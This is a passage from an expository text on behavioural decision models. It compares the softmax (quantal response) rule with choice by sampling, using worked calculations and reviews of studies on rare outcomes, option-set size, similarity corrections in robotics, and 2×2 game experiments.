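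The workers' responses to recent payoffs also support the sampling model. In the two groups where Erev and colleagues reported this analysis, workers were more likely to choose a key after it had given the best payoff than after it had not, typically by 16 percentage points. The sampling model predicted about the same difference, while the running average predicted 41 points. On this evidence, reliance on small samples describes the neglect of rare outcomes better than strong reliance on the latest outcome does, at least when the payoffs follow no pattern that people could detect. Erev and colleagues do not claim that the workers literally drew past trials at random.

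The workers repeated their previous choice about 80% of the time, more often than either model predicted. To see how ignoring this habit affects the estimates, Erev and colleagues simulated people who follow one of the two models with an ε of 0.01 but often repeat their last choice. When the simulated people repeated themselves 90% of the time, fitting the running-average model gave an ε of 0.70, while the sampling model's ε rose only to 0.03. A habit unrelated to payoffs can therefore greatly change the noise parameter of a misspecified model, and some models are much more vulnerable to this than others.

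### Drawing extreme outcomes more often

So far, the sampler has drawn each outcome with its true probability. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that this would be a bad way to use a few draws. They give the example of Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, where a person who sampled this way would need 51 draws to decline the game 99.99% of the time. The same person would need almost 700,000 draws to have an even chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster at all.

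They propose that extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their probability warrants. If Δu(o) is the gain or loss in utility from outcome o compared with declining the gamble, the probability of drawing that outcome is proportional to

$$p(o)\,\bigl|\Delta u(o)-E[\Delta u]\bigr|$$

where p(o) is the true probability and E[Δu] is the expected gain. Drawing outcomes in these proportions minimizes the variance of the estimated gain, provided that the person gives less weight to the outcomes that come up too often. The right weight is one divided by the outcome's distance from the expected gain. A person cannot know the expected gain before estimating it, so in the version of the model that covers memory, a reference point from past experience takes its place.

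When a gamble has only two outcomes, the formula makes both equally likely to come to mind, because their distances from the mean, multiplied by their probabilities, are equal. In the second gamble, the prize of 32 contributes 0.1 × 28.8 = 2.88 and the zero contributes 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.88, so the prize makes up half of the draws even though its probability is only 10%.

Suppose the person draws five outcomes this way and averages them without adjusting the weights. The calculated probability of taking the gamble is then 19% for the first and 97% for the second. The fitted β is about −7.3 for the first and 17.2 for the second, the opposite signs from ordinary sampling. With the weights that Lieder and colleagues derive, and utility equal to points, the person takes each gamble exactly half the time and β is zero for both. Whether the error reverses or disappears therefore depends on how well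 people correct for outcomes that come to mind too easily. The students who read descriptions took the second gamble somewhat more often than the first (48% against 36%), which fits an incomplete correction, but with 25 students per choice the difference could be due to chance.

In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) used gambles with two equally likely payoffs. The same people chose very differently when they learned the payoffs from experience than when the payoffs were described to them. Neither payoff was rare, so overlooked rare outcomes cannot explain the difference. The results suggest that people who learn from experience give extreme payoffs more weight.

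*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) tested how rarity and extremity combine by having 250 students choose repeatedly with full feedback. One group chose between a sure 4 points and a 10% chance of 40, and the other between a sure 36 points and a 90% chance of 40. The options in each pair have the same expected value, so a softmax rule based on expected payoffs predicts that both groups will gamble half the time, for any β. In the second half of the experiment, the first group took the gamble 24% of the time and the second group 91%.

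Both groups thus behaved as if the rare outcome hardly existed, but the neglect was milder when the rare outcome was also one of the most extreme in the experiment. The second group also chose between a sure loss of 36 points and a gamble that lost 40 points 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. The rare outcome here, zero, was not extreme, and the students took the gamble only 7% of the time, compared with 24% for the gamble with the rare prize of 40. This comparison sets gains against losses, so extremity may not be the only cause of the difference.

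In simulations by Mason and colleagues, a sample size of three fit the data best. By calculation, a sampler with this sample size chooses the two gambles for gains 27% and 73% of the time. Making extreme outcomes slightly more likely to enter the sample reproduced the difference between the groups, but it also moves the 27% further from the observed 24%. In this experiment, people still neglected rare outcomes, but less so when those outcomes were extreme.

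### Adding probability weights

A common response to such errors is to keep the softmax rule and change the values. Prospect theory, the best-known descriptive theory of choice under risk, multiplies each payoff by a weight that depends on its probability. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016), in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*, use a standard formula for this weight:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

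With γ at 1, the weight equals the probability. Below 1, small probabilities receive too much weight, and above 1 they receive too little.

With a γ of about 1.047, a single β of about 4.35 reproduces both choice rates of the five-draw sampler, 74% and 41%. This resolves the conflict between the β values of 5.2 and −1.8. The probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.091, so the second gamble is worth 2.9 points, just under the sure 3. The value of the first gamble rises to 3.24 points.

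But two parameters can be expected to fit two choice rates, and the fitted rule predicts poorly when the prize changes. If the prize rises from 32 to 100 points or falls to 20, the sampler still takes the gamble 41% of the time, because one win in five draws is enough to make it choose the gamble at any of these prizes. The fitted rule predicts almost 100% for the larger prize and less than 1% for the smaller one. The fitted weights also depend on how many outcomes the person draws. Fitting the two gambles takes a γ barely above 1 with ten draws and about 1.12 with eleven. Part of the drift in β now appears in γ, and a researcher may mistake it for a change in the person's attitude to probability.

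Noti and colleagues had to adjust for something similar when they predicted choices in a competition where people faced each problem 25 times, in five blocks, and saw the outcomes from the second block on. In addition to the weighting formula, their model divides every probability of 2% or less by the block number. A 2% chance in the first block therefore counts as 0.4% in the fifth, although the gamble has not changed.

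Wulff and colleagues list 12 published analyses in which people who learned from experience gave rare outcomes too little weight and 14 in which they gave them too much. The studies used different methods, and the best-fitting weights also depended on whether one of the options was a sure amount. Using data from the same choice competition, one team estimated weights above the true probabilities and another estimated weights below them.

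## More options: from two alternatives to many

When people choose by sampling, adding options to a choice problem can raise or lower β. It rises if they draw as many outcomes from each option as before, and falls if they spread the same total number of draws over more options. The effect also depends on whether the new options resemble the old ones, because people may judge similar options from the same draws.

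### Dividing up the draws

Suppose one option is worth €1 more on average than each of the others, which are all equally good. Payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of €3.46, so the average of 12 draws has a standard error of €1. The person picks the best option if its average beats the highest of the other averages. With m options and a gap of d standard errors, the probability of this is

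$$P(\text{best})=\int \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

Here φ(x − d) is the normal density of the best option's average at x, and Φ(x) raised to the power m − 1 is the chance that all the other averages fall below x. The β that reproduces this probability, for a value gap of Δ, is

$$\beta=\frac{1}{\Delta}\,\ln\frac{(m-1)\,P(\text{best})}{1-P(\text{best})}$$

The next table gives the calculated values for two people. One draws 12 outcomes from each option, however many options there are. The other divides a total of 24 draws equally among the options.

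| Options | Picks best, 12 draws per option | β (per euro) | Picks best, 24 draws in total | β (per euro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 1.15 | 76% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 63% | 1.24 | 58% | 1.01 |
| 4 | 55% | 1.31 | 46% | 0.93 |
| 8 | 39% | 1.48 | 24% | 0.77 |

Both people find the best option less often as the number of options grows. The softmax rule also predicts a decline, but the predicted decline is too steep for the person with 12 draws per option. With β fixed at 1.15, the rule gives this person a 31% chance of finding the best of eight options, when the true figure is 39%. To match the 39%, β has to rise to 1.48.

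This happens because of the shape of the error distribution, which matters little when there are only two options. The softmax rule assumes Gumbel errors, which are large and positive more often than normal errors. With seven worse options, one is therefore quite likely to look excellent by luck. Sample averages make this less likely, so extra options draw a sampler away from the best one less often than the softmax rule implies.

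The size of the value gap has little effect on these coefficients. With a gap of €0.50 instead of €1, β is 1.13 for two options and 1.54 for eight. A researcher who used only sets of eight would therefore see a fairly stable β and have no reason to suspect that it depends on the number of options.

For the person with 24 draws in total, the effect of having fewer draws per option outweighs the first effect. Eight options get only three draws each, which doubles the standard error of each average to €2, and β falls by a third. To keep β at 1.15, the person would need about seven draws per option, or 56 in total. When the number of options increases from two to eight, β therefore rises if the total number of draws more than roughly doubles and falls otherwise.

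The total number of draws is not enough to predict β, because people may not divide their draws equally among the options. Someone might sample only two of the eight options at random, drawing 12 times from each. The best option is one of those two a quarter of the time, and the person chooses it 19% of the time overall, which gives a β of 0.50. This person takes as many draws as someone who draws three times from each option, but the fitted β is lower because the researcher's formula includes six options that the person never considered. A person could also draw a few times from every option and then concentrate on the promising ones, which should work better than equal shares.

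### Similar options and shared draws

Under the softmax rule, adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. A sampler violates this property even when all draws are independent. With 12 draws per option, the odds of choosing the best option rather than any particular other option rise from 3.2 to 1 with two options to 4.4 to 1 with eight.

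The violation is larger when options are similar. In the earlier example, a person chooses between a sure €4 and a ticket that pays €10 half the time. A person who draws two outcomes from the ticket chooses it 75% of the time. If a second ticket with the same prize and probability is added, it may depend on the same coin toss as the first or on a separate one.

If both tickets depend on the same toss, someone who imagines two tosses sees the same average for each ticket. The person still wants a ticket 75% of the time and picks one of the two at random. If the tickets depend on separate tosses, the person imagines two outcomes for each ticket and takes the sure €4 only if all four are losses, which happens one time in 16.

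| Options | Each ticket | Sure €4 | Fitted β (per euro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket | 75% | 25% | 1.10 |
| Two tickets, same toss | 37.5% | 25% | 0.41 |
| Two tickets, separate tosses | 46.9% | 6.3% | 2.01 |
| Softmax prediction for two tickets, β = 1.10 | 42.9% | 14.3% | 1.10 |

The expected values are the same in both cases, so a softmax rule with a given β predicts the same choices. The sampler's choices differ, so the fitted β is five times as high with separate tosses as with a shared one. With four tickets on the same toss, β would be −0.29. The person would still take a ticket 75% of the time, but would choose each individual ticket less often than the sure €4.

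The same problem arises when a robot has to predict how someone will move. Roboticists often apply the softmax rule to whole trajectories, and many of these are near copies of one another. If one route passes to the left of an obstacle and three almost identical routes pass to the right, and all four are equally good, the rule predicts that people will go left a quarter of the time.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, changed the rule so that similar trajectories share their probability. They adapted a model in which a person first picks an attribute and then one of the options that have it. In their version, each option's softmax weight is divided by its total similarity to all the options, including itself:

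$$P(i)\propto\frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

The similarity s between two options is highest when they are identical and approaches zero as they differ more. If s is 1 for identical options and 0 for entirely different ones, three copies of a route each get a third of the weight a single route would get. For trajectories, Bobu and colleagues measure similarity by features such as distance from an obstacle. The softmax rule is the special case in which no two options resemble each other.

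This correction gives exactly the sampler's choice rates for two tickets on the same toss, without changing β. But it makes the prediction worse for tickets on separate tosses, where it would again give 25% for the sure €4 when the true figure is 6.3%. The tickets' prizes and probabilities are equally similar in both cases, so a similarity measure based on these alone cannot reflect whether a person judges the tickets from the same draws.

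Bobu and colleagues tested their rule with 80 online participants, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle, an equally short route on each side of it and a longer route through it. The other group saw two additional short routes on the right. In the group with one short route on each side, 47.5% went left. From this rate, the softmax rule predicts that 23% of the other group would go left, while the corrected rule predicts 47.5%. The observed share was 41%.

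The observed share differed from the softmax prediction by a statistically significant amount, but not from the corrected rule's prediction. However, the group with the extra routes had only 37 people, so a 95% interval for their share runs from about 25% to 56% (calculated from the published figures). The corrected rule's prediction could therefore still be far from the true share. The rule also predicts that people spread evenly over the three routes on the right, whereas they tended to favor one.

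If all four routes are equally good, the softmax rule gives each a probability of 25% for any β, so no β can fit the 41%. To fit it, a researcher would have to assume that people value the left route more than any route on the right, although the people who saw only one route on each side slightly preferred the right.

It is often unclear which options to count. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so a researcher has to compare an observed movement with a limited set of alternatives. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide an arm that was carrying a mug, and compared their movements with random sets of 10 to 1,000 trajectories. They first inferred what a person wanted from a single movement that kept the mug away from a laptop. With sets of up to 100 trajectories, the softmax rule's conclusions varied more from one random set to another than the corrected rule's did. With 300 or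 more, there was no significant difference. When they pooled the movements of all 12 people, the softmax rule gave the more consistent conclusions.

People may also choose among plans instead of single steps. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone crossing a city who decides between walking and taking a taxi, without considering every possible route or the option of borrowing a friend's bicycle. In their model, the person applies a softmax rule with a fixed β to a list of single steps and ready-made plans. The same route can appear more than once, as a series of steps and as part of a plan, and each appearance adds to its probability. The model treats these duplicates as a real feature of how people plan. Whether duplicates should add to an option's probability or split it therefore depends on how the person chooses.

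### Choosing among 32 gambles

In experiments where people draw outcomes before choosing, they take more draws in total from larger option sets but fewer per option. Noguchi and Hills (2014), in *Context effects and risk amplification*, built on an experiment in which 64 students at the University of Warwick chose from sets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 gambles and could draw from any gamble as often as they liked before deciding. The students showed this pattern, and they also looked at a smaller share of the gambles as the sets grew.

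Their behavior thus lay between that of the two people in the calculation, though the students also ignored some options. With eight or more gambles, they did no better at finding high expected values than someone choosing at random, so a softmax rule fitted to these choices would probably have a β close to zero. But they consistently preferred gambles with high averages in their own draws, and even more so in the larger sets. The low β would therefore reflect a lack of information about each gamble, not carelessness in using it.

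The order of the sets also mattered. Students who began with two gambles and worked up to 32 took more draws than students who began with 32. They also did better than random choice in the sets of two and four, while students who began with 32 did not reliably do so in any set. The β for a choice between two gambles can therefore depend on how many options the person faced earlier.

Noguchi and Hills then looked at how the number of options affects risk taking. They ran one experiment online with 131 people and another in a laboratory at Warwick with 101. Some participants chose from two options and others from 32. Half the options in each set were safe, with a payoff probability between 80% and 100%, and half were risky, with a large payoff that came at most 20% of the time. Some participants drew outcomes, while others read the payoffs and probabilities. Everyone made three choices about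 gains and three about losses.

Within a set, all safe options had the same expected value, and so did all risky ones. A softmax rule with a fixed β therefore predicts the same share of risky choices from two options as from 32, because going from two to 32 multiplies the number of each kind by 16. But in both experiments, participants who drew outcomes chose risky options for gains significantly more often with 32 options than with two, while the share did not change significantly among those who read descriptions.

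Choice by sampling can explain the increase. Suppose a person draws once from each option, and every risky option pays $9 with probability 0.1 while every safe option pays $0.90 for certain. With two options, the person sees the $9 and takes the risky option 10% of the time. With 32 options, 16 of them risky, the person sees at least one $9 and takes a risky option 81% of the time. Noguchi and Hills use a similar example with 20 options and get 88%, but they count all 20 as risky. If only half were risky, the figure would be 65%.

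Small samples make people neglect rare prizes when there are few options and pursue them when there are many. The chance of missing any one prize is the same in both cases, but someone who samples many risky options is likely to see a rare prize from at least one of them.

The effect on β depends on whether the risky or the safe options are worth more. For gains, the risky options had an expected value 10% lower than the safe ones in the online experiment and 10% higher in the laboratory. The more frequent risky choices would therefore lower β online and raise it in the laboratory.

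Changing the prize in the example from $9 to $8.10 shows how far β could move. The risky options are then worth $0.09 less than the safe ones, and the calculated β is about 24 per dollar with two options and −16 with 32. With a prize of $9.90, the risky options are worth $0.09 more, and β is about −24 with two options and 16 with 32. The choices are the same for both prizes. These values are extreme because each option is sampled only once and the value gap is small, but neither condition is needed for β to move in opposite directions for the two prizes.

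Random choice cannot explain the participants' risk seeking in the larger sets. For each person, Noguchi and Hills ranked the sampled options by average payoff, on a scale where random choice would give a mean of 0.50. With 32 options, the chosen option had a mean rank of 0.85 in the online experiment and 0.90 in the laboratory. The analysis excludes choices of options that the person had never sampled, which made up about 11% of choices online and 7% in the laboratory.

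For losses, the number of options made no significant difference. A sampler would also show a smaller change for losses than for gains. Suppose a risky option loses $9 with probability 0.1 and a safe one always loses $0.90. A person who draws once from each of two such options sees no loss from the risky one 90% of the time and chooses it. With 32 options, at least one risky option almost certainly shows no loss, so the rate of risky choices can only rise from 90% to nearly 100%.

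Drawing more samples from each option does little to prevent the increase in risk taking for gains, according to *Experience‐Based Decisions Favor Riskier Alternatives in Large Sets* (2015). Noguchi and Hills simulated choosing by the highest single payoff, by the highest average, and by a version of prospect theory applied to the observed frequencies. The risky and safe options had the same expected value. With more than 12 options, all three rules led to risky choices more than half the time, even after 20 draws from each option.

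### Surveys with more alternatives

Survey researchers who study preferences have long worried about the number of options. In a choice experiment, respondents repeatedly pick from a few described products or policies, and the researcher infers how much they value each attribute. In *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, DeShazo and Fermo (2002) studied how the complexity of choice sets affects the consistency of the answers.

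Researchers can measure changes in consistency with a heteroscedastic logit model, a softmax rule that allows β to differ between groups of choices. If respondents have the same preferences in every group, researchers can set β to 1 for sets of three, for example, and estimate its relative value for sets of six. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011) used such a model in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?* They gave respondents surveys with different numbers of alternatives and questions, and let β depend on both.

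Such a model shows the drift but does not explain it. For the person who draws 12 outcomes from every option, going from three options to six would raise β from 1.24 to 1.41, or by 13%, without any change in effort or accuracy per option. A survey researcher who found such an increase might conclude that larger sets make respondents concentrate more. A fall in β would be better evidence that respondents gave each alternative less attention, because β would rise if they sampled with independent draws and their attention to each alternative stayed constant.

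The comparison also requires similar people in each group. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let respondents choose sets of three, four or six alternatives, and 30% picked the largest. Respondents whose earlier answers were least noisy were the most likely to pick sets of six. If a researcher fitted β separately to each group, the sets of six could appear to produce more consistent choices only because more consistent people had picked them. Assigning the number of alternatives at random avoids this problem.

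## One noise parameter for many games

A set of games that vary in payoffs, probabilities and spread all at once is a demanding test for any model that describes them all with one number. That number is λ for the softmax rule and the sample size n for choice by sampling. If people sample with a fixed n, the same n should fit every game, while the fitted λ should change from game to game.

A single game cannot show which description is better. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any choice frequencies in any game if the researcher may choose any noise distribution. Suppose people take the worse of two options 40% of the time. The researcher can give this option a random error that exceeds the value gap 40% of the time and is negative otherwise, so that it averages zero. The model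 then fits perfectly, even if people were choosing by sampling.

The model becomes testable when the researcher limits how the noise may change between games, such as by keeping λ constant. Haile and colleagues point out that researchers have typically estimated a new λ for each version of a game. Among the exceptions they list, one study used a single noise distribution to explain how choices in the traveler's dilemma game changed with the payoffs. Another formally tested a fixed distribution and rejected it, and a third found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games.

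### Twelve games in Bonn

*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compared a constant λ with a constant sample size on the same data. The experiment divided 864 students in Bonn into 108 independent groups of eight, and each group played only one of 12 games for 200 rounds. Four students in each group always played as player 1 and four as player 2, with opponents drawn at random from the group each round. The students learned their opponent's choice after every round and earned about €24 on average.

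In six of the games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. Game 1 was one of these (player 1's payoff comes first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 goes up 9% of the time and player 2 goes left 91% of the time.

Selten and Chmura tested two models of sampling. In action sampling, a player draws a sample of the other side's choices:

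1. Player 1 recalls seven past choices by people in player 2's role.
2. Player 1 works out whether up or down would have earned more in total against these seven choices.
3. Player 1 takes the option that would have earned more, or picks at random if they tie.
4. Player 2 does the same with seven past choices by people in player 1's role.

Play is in equilibrium when the choices that result from these samples have the same frequencies as the choices the players sampled from.

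In game 1, up earns 1 point more than down against left, but 10 points less against right. A single right among the seven choices is therefore enough to make down look better, and player 1 goes up only after seven lefts. For the same reason, player 2 goes left only after seven downs. If p is the share of up and q the share of left, the equilibrium solves

$$p=q^7,\qquad q=(1-p)^7$$

which gives about 6% for up and 66% for left.

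Payoff sampling is the draw-and-average procedure applied to a game. A player recalls the payoffs from six rounds of playing each option, adds up each set and takes the option with the larger sum. The player does not need to know the payoff table. In game 1, player 1 goes up if the opponent went left in all six of the rounds recalled for up and in at least one of the six recalled for down. If the opponent went left in all six up rounds but in none of the down rounds, the sums tie at 60 points.

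The next table compares the predictions for game 1 with the students' average choices. The values in the row for λ = 1 are calculated and do not come from the paper.

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9% | 91% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 8.84 | 7% | 88% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1 | 4% | 63% |
| Action sampling, seven observations | 6% | 66% |
| Payoff sampling, six draws per option | 7% | 64% |
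| Students | 8% | 69% |

Selten and Chmura argue that the sampling models have an advantage in principle because, once the sample size is fixed, the payoffs of a game determine how noisy the choices are. Quantal response equilibrium has no theory that connects λ to the payoffs, so they treated λ as a constant of human behavior and estimated one value, 8.84, for all 12 games. They rejected fitting λ to each game because that would use one free parameter per game to predict only two numbers, the shares of up and left.

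The sample size is also fitted, though a well-known paper on the capacity of short-term memory had given them reason to expect seven. They reported that seven fitted better than any other size from two to ten. For payoff sampling, six fitted best.

The other six games also tested whether λ is constant. Selten and Chmura built each one by adding a constant to player 1's payoffs in the right column and to player 2's payoffs in the top row. This does not change what either player gains by switching options, so quantal response equilibrium with a constant λ predicts the same play in both versions, as does action sampling. But students went up 14% of the time and left 56% of the time in the altered version of game 1, compared with 8% and 69% in the original. Payoff sampling does predict a difference, because its draws for the two options come from different rounds, though for this pair it predicts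 a small change in the opposite direction.

### The correction and the reply

Selten and Chmura reported that both sampling models clearly outperformed quantal response equilibrium. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalyzed the data and corrected some errors. They found that Nash equilibrium fitted worst and that the two sampling models, quantal response equilibrium and impulse balance equilibrium performed about equally well. Impulse balance equilibrium has no noise parameter and assumes that players shift toward the option that would have paid more, counting losses twice.

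Most of the apparent failure of quantal response equilibrium came from a λ that was much too high. The error for each game, calculated from the published averages, is the sum of the squared errors in the predicted shares of up and left. Its average over the 12 games is 0.021 with a λ of 8.84, but only 0.005 with a λ of 1. Action sampling with seven observations scores 0.006. The remaining difference between the two models is small enough to depend on the exact sample size and on how much weight each game gets.

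Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections in their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, but disputed that the models were equally good. They used a permutation test, which compares two models' errors group by group and estimates how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. Over all 108 groups, payoff sampling beat quantal response equilibrium at the 5% level and action sampling beat it at the 10% level. Payoff sampling also did better in the 72 groups whose payoffs had a constant total. In the other 36 groups, neither sampling model differed significantly from quantal response equilibrium.

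Selten and colleagues conclude that the comparison clearly favors the sampling models. "Clearly" seems too strong for action sampling, whose advantage is significant only at the 10% level and only when they pool all the groups. But none of their tests favored quantal response equilibrium over a sampling model.

### Why a constant λ did so well

The stakes varied little across the 12 games. In game 1, player 1 gains 1 point by playing up instead of down when player 2 plays left, and 10 points by playing down instead of up when player 2 plays right. The two corresponding gains add up to 11 points for each player in all 12 games. Because the stakes were so similar, sampling with a fixed n would not produce the large drift in λ that multiplying the payoffs causes.

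If players followed action sampling with seven observations, λ for player 1 would be between 0.6 and 1.7 per point, depending on the game. For the students in that role, the λ that reproduces their average choices, given their opponents' average choices, is between 0.4 and 1.2. A single λ near 1 is therefore a reasonable summary of both, and these games are poorly suited to distinguishing a constant λ from a constant n. The earlier experiment by McKelvey and colleagues, which multiplied payoffs by four, distinguishes the two more clearly.

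These values for the students take the opponents' observed choices as given. A researcher can instead require that both players' choices form an equilibrium at the fitted λ. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) shows that the two methods give systematically different results, and that the difference can be stark in games where players have to randomize. Part of the variation in published λs may therefore come from the estimation method.

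Player 2's choices are harder for a softmax rule to explain. In four of the 12 games, students in this role went left more than half the time although right would have earned more points on average, so their λ would be negative. In Game 2, for example, left earns 2 points more than right if the opponent goes down and 9 points less if the opponent goes up. The opponents went up 22% of the time, so right was worth about 0.4 points more per round. The students still went left 53% of the time.

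Action sampling explains this case. A player with seven observations goes left unless at least two of them are up. Against opponents who go up 22% of the time, this player's calculated rate of going left is also 53%. Small samples too often miss the less common event, as they did for the gambles with a rare large prize.

The same calculation is less accurate for the other three games, in which the players' payoffs did not add up to a constant total. It predicts that students would choose left 35%, 45% and 50% of the time, but they chose it 56%, 59% and 70% of the time, possibly because these games left some room for cooperation. In a pilot experiment with a similar game, students often said they had tried to cooperate.

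### Sample sizes from one to twelve

Brunner and colleagues also applied the models to older experiments, including the four games of McKelvey and colleagues, and tested versions in which losses count more than gains. This produced four estimates for each parameter. According to Selten and colleagues, λ ranged from 0 to 3.62. The sample size ranged from 1 to 12 for action sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff sampling.

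So the sample size also varied. The larger of the two ranges extends beyond the sizes from two to ten that Selten and Chmura originally compared. Selten and colleagues ask what such parameters can teach us about behavior if they vary this much even among the simplest games. They would prefer a model that derives its parameters from the structure of the game or from people's cognitive abilities, such as memory.

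We cannot tell from the ranges which parameter varied less. The lowest λ is 0, so its range cannot be expressed as a ratio. Some of that range could also come from experiments that used payoffs of different sizes, since λ depends on the unit of payoff. A change of units cannot explain the variation in sample size, which is a count.

However, a large change in sample size affects choices less than one might expect. In the normal approximation, precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so going from 1 draw to 6 raises it by a factor of about 2.4, and going from 1 to 12 by about 3.5.

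Two of the four estimates also come from a single game, analyzed with and without extra weight on losses. Any difference between these two must come from the model, since the people and their choices were the same. The estimates for McKelvey and colleagues' games come from only eight groups, compared with 108 in Bonn. Selten and colleagues also warn against transferring parameters from a few very similar games to a wider class. This evidence is enough to reject a universal sample size of six or seven, but we can learn little from it about how much a given person's sample size changes from one game to another.

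### Precision that depends on the game

Researchers can also let the precision of choices depend on the payoffs instead of assuming it is constant. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, using 93,460 decisions by 4,673 online participants in 2,416 games (1,208 payoff tables, each counted once for each player's role). Each participant played 20 games against changing opponents and saw no results until the end, so they had no past payoffs to sample from. Anyone who sampled would have had to imagine what the opponent might do.

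Their basic model is a softmax rule with a coefficient η, which plays the same role as λ. The value of an option depends on what a player expects the opponent to do. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random, and a level-2 player expects to face a level-1 player. The model also allows for risk aversion.

Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the choice frequencies directly from a game's eight payoffs, and used it as a benchmark for other models. Nash equilibrium achieved 22% of the network's improvement over random guessing, and a level-1 softmax model with one λ for all games achieved 82%.

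Letting a second neural network set λ for each game based on its payoffs raised the level-1 model from 82% to 91%, halving the remaining gap. A level-2 model rose from 86% to 96% when both the players' own precision and the precision they expected of their opponents could vary by game. The best model, which also let the depth of reasoning vary, reached 97%.

These gains do not prove that precision itself varies. With two options, the model predicts only one number per game, the share of people who choose a given row. If the model assigns a higher value to the more popular option, some λ will reproduce that share exactly. The network's λ could therefore be compensating for errors in the values. Zhu and colleagues tested each model on games left out of its training data, so the network must have learned real regularities in the payoffs, but some of these may not concern how precisely people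 choose.

### Complexity and harder sampling

Zhu and colleagues then used a regression that discards weak predictors to find which features of the games go with a low λ. They combined the remaining features into an index of complexity. The fitted λ was lower when players needed more steps of reasoning about each other to reach an equilibrium, and when the options involved harder trade-offs. The index also includes the variance of the payoffs, the number of equilibria, whether an equilibrium has better payoffs than other outcomes, and how unequal or asymmetric the players' payoffs are.

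A follow-up experiment tested the index with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants. As before, the share of people who chose an option changed less with the difference in value when games were more complex. People also took longer and were less sure that they had made the best choice, but these two relationships were weak. Their correlations were 0.23 and 0.24, so the index explained only about 5% or 6% of the variation between games in response time and confidence.

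Some of this complexity could simply be harder sampling. In Zhu and colleagues' example of a participant's screen, option A gives 17 points if the opponent picks C and 30 if the opponent picks D. Option B gives 34 and 15. Against an opponent who picks at random, B averages 1 point more than A, but it gives 17 points more if the opponent picks C and 15 fewer if the opponent picks D.

Suppose a player imagines four choices by the opponent and takes the option that does better against them. This player would take B 69% of the time, which corresponds to a λ of 0.8 per point. If B instead gained 3 points in one case and lost 1 in the other, it would still be worth 1 point more on average, but the same player would take it 81% of the time, and λ would be 1.5. The larger trade-off in the first game nearly halves λ, although the player draws the same number of outcomes and compares them without error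 in both games. Higher payoff variance can lower λ in the same way.

This explanation fits the number of reasoning steps less well, because more steps need not make the payoffs more variable. More steps could still make each draw harder, if a player has to work out what the opponent expects before imagining a choice, and people might then take fewer draws. The longer response times are consistent with this, but equally consistent with people making mistakes in a long calculation.

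Zhu and colleagues did not fit a sampling model or measure how many outcomes people considered, so they did not show that complexity reflects harder sampling. To test this with their data, a researcher could simulate players who sample with the same n in all 2,416 games, fit λ to the simulated choices as it was fitted to the real ones, and compare how the two fits vary with the complexity index. If λ fell about as steeply with complexity for the simulated players as for real people, a constant sample size could explain the pattern. If it fell less steeply for the simulated players, people would have to be drawing fewer outcomes in complex games or making some other kind of error.

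## Sampling procedures that do produce a softmax

So far we have assumed that people sample possible outcomes of each option and compare the averages. A person can also sample the options themselves, considering one after another until one seems good enough. Under a certain rule for accepting options, the choice probabilities follow a softmax rule exactly, and β stays the same when the stakes or the option set change. Whether sampling makes β shift therefore depends on what the person samples and how they compare the samples.

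### Accepting or rejecting one option at a time

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe how a person could choose by rejection sampling:

1. An option x comes to mind with probability Q(x), which reflects what the person already knows about good choices (the prior).
2. The person accepts it with probability e raised to β(U(x) − U\*). Here U(x) is the option's value, and U\* is a target at least as high as the value of the best option.
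3. If the person rejects it, another option comes to mind, possibly the same one again. This continues until the person accepts one.

The chance that any given proposal ends the search is

$$p=\sum_x Q(x)\,e^{\beta(U(x)-U^*)}$$

Every proposal starts afresh, so the probability of ending up with option x is its share of this sum:

$$P(x)=\frac{Q(x)\,e^{\beta(U(x)-U^*)}}{p}=\frac{Q(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_y Q(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}}$$

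The target cancels out, and if all options are equally likely to come to mind, Q does too, which leaves the ordinary softmax rule. The person needs 1/p proposals on average to accept one.

Take three options worth €6, €5 and €4, with a β of 1 per euro, a target of €6 and equal chances of coming to mind:

| Option | Comes to mind | Acceptance rate | Both, per proposal | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
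| €6 | 33.3% | 100% | 33.3% | 67% |
| €5 | 33.3% | 36.8% | 12.3% | 24% |
| €4 | 33.3% | 13.5% | 4.5% | 9% |

The person accepts half of all proposals, so they consider two on average. A target of €7 would give the same choices but take 5.4 proposals on average. A target of €5 is too low, because the person would accept the €6 and €5 options equally readily. The choice probabilities would be 42%, 42% and 16%, and the fitted β would fall to 0.41.

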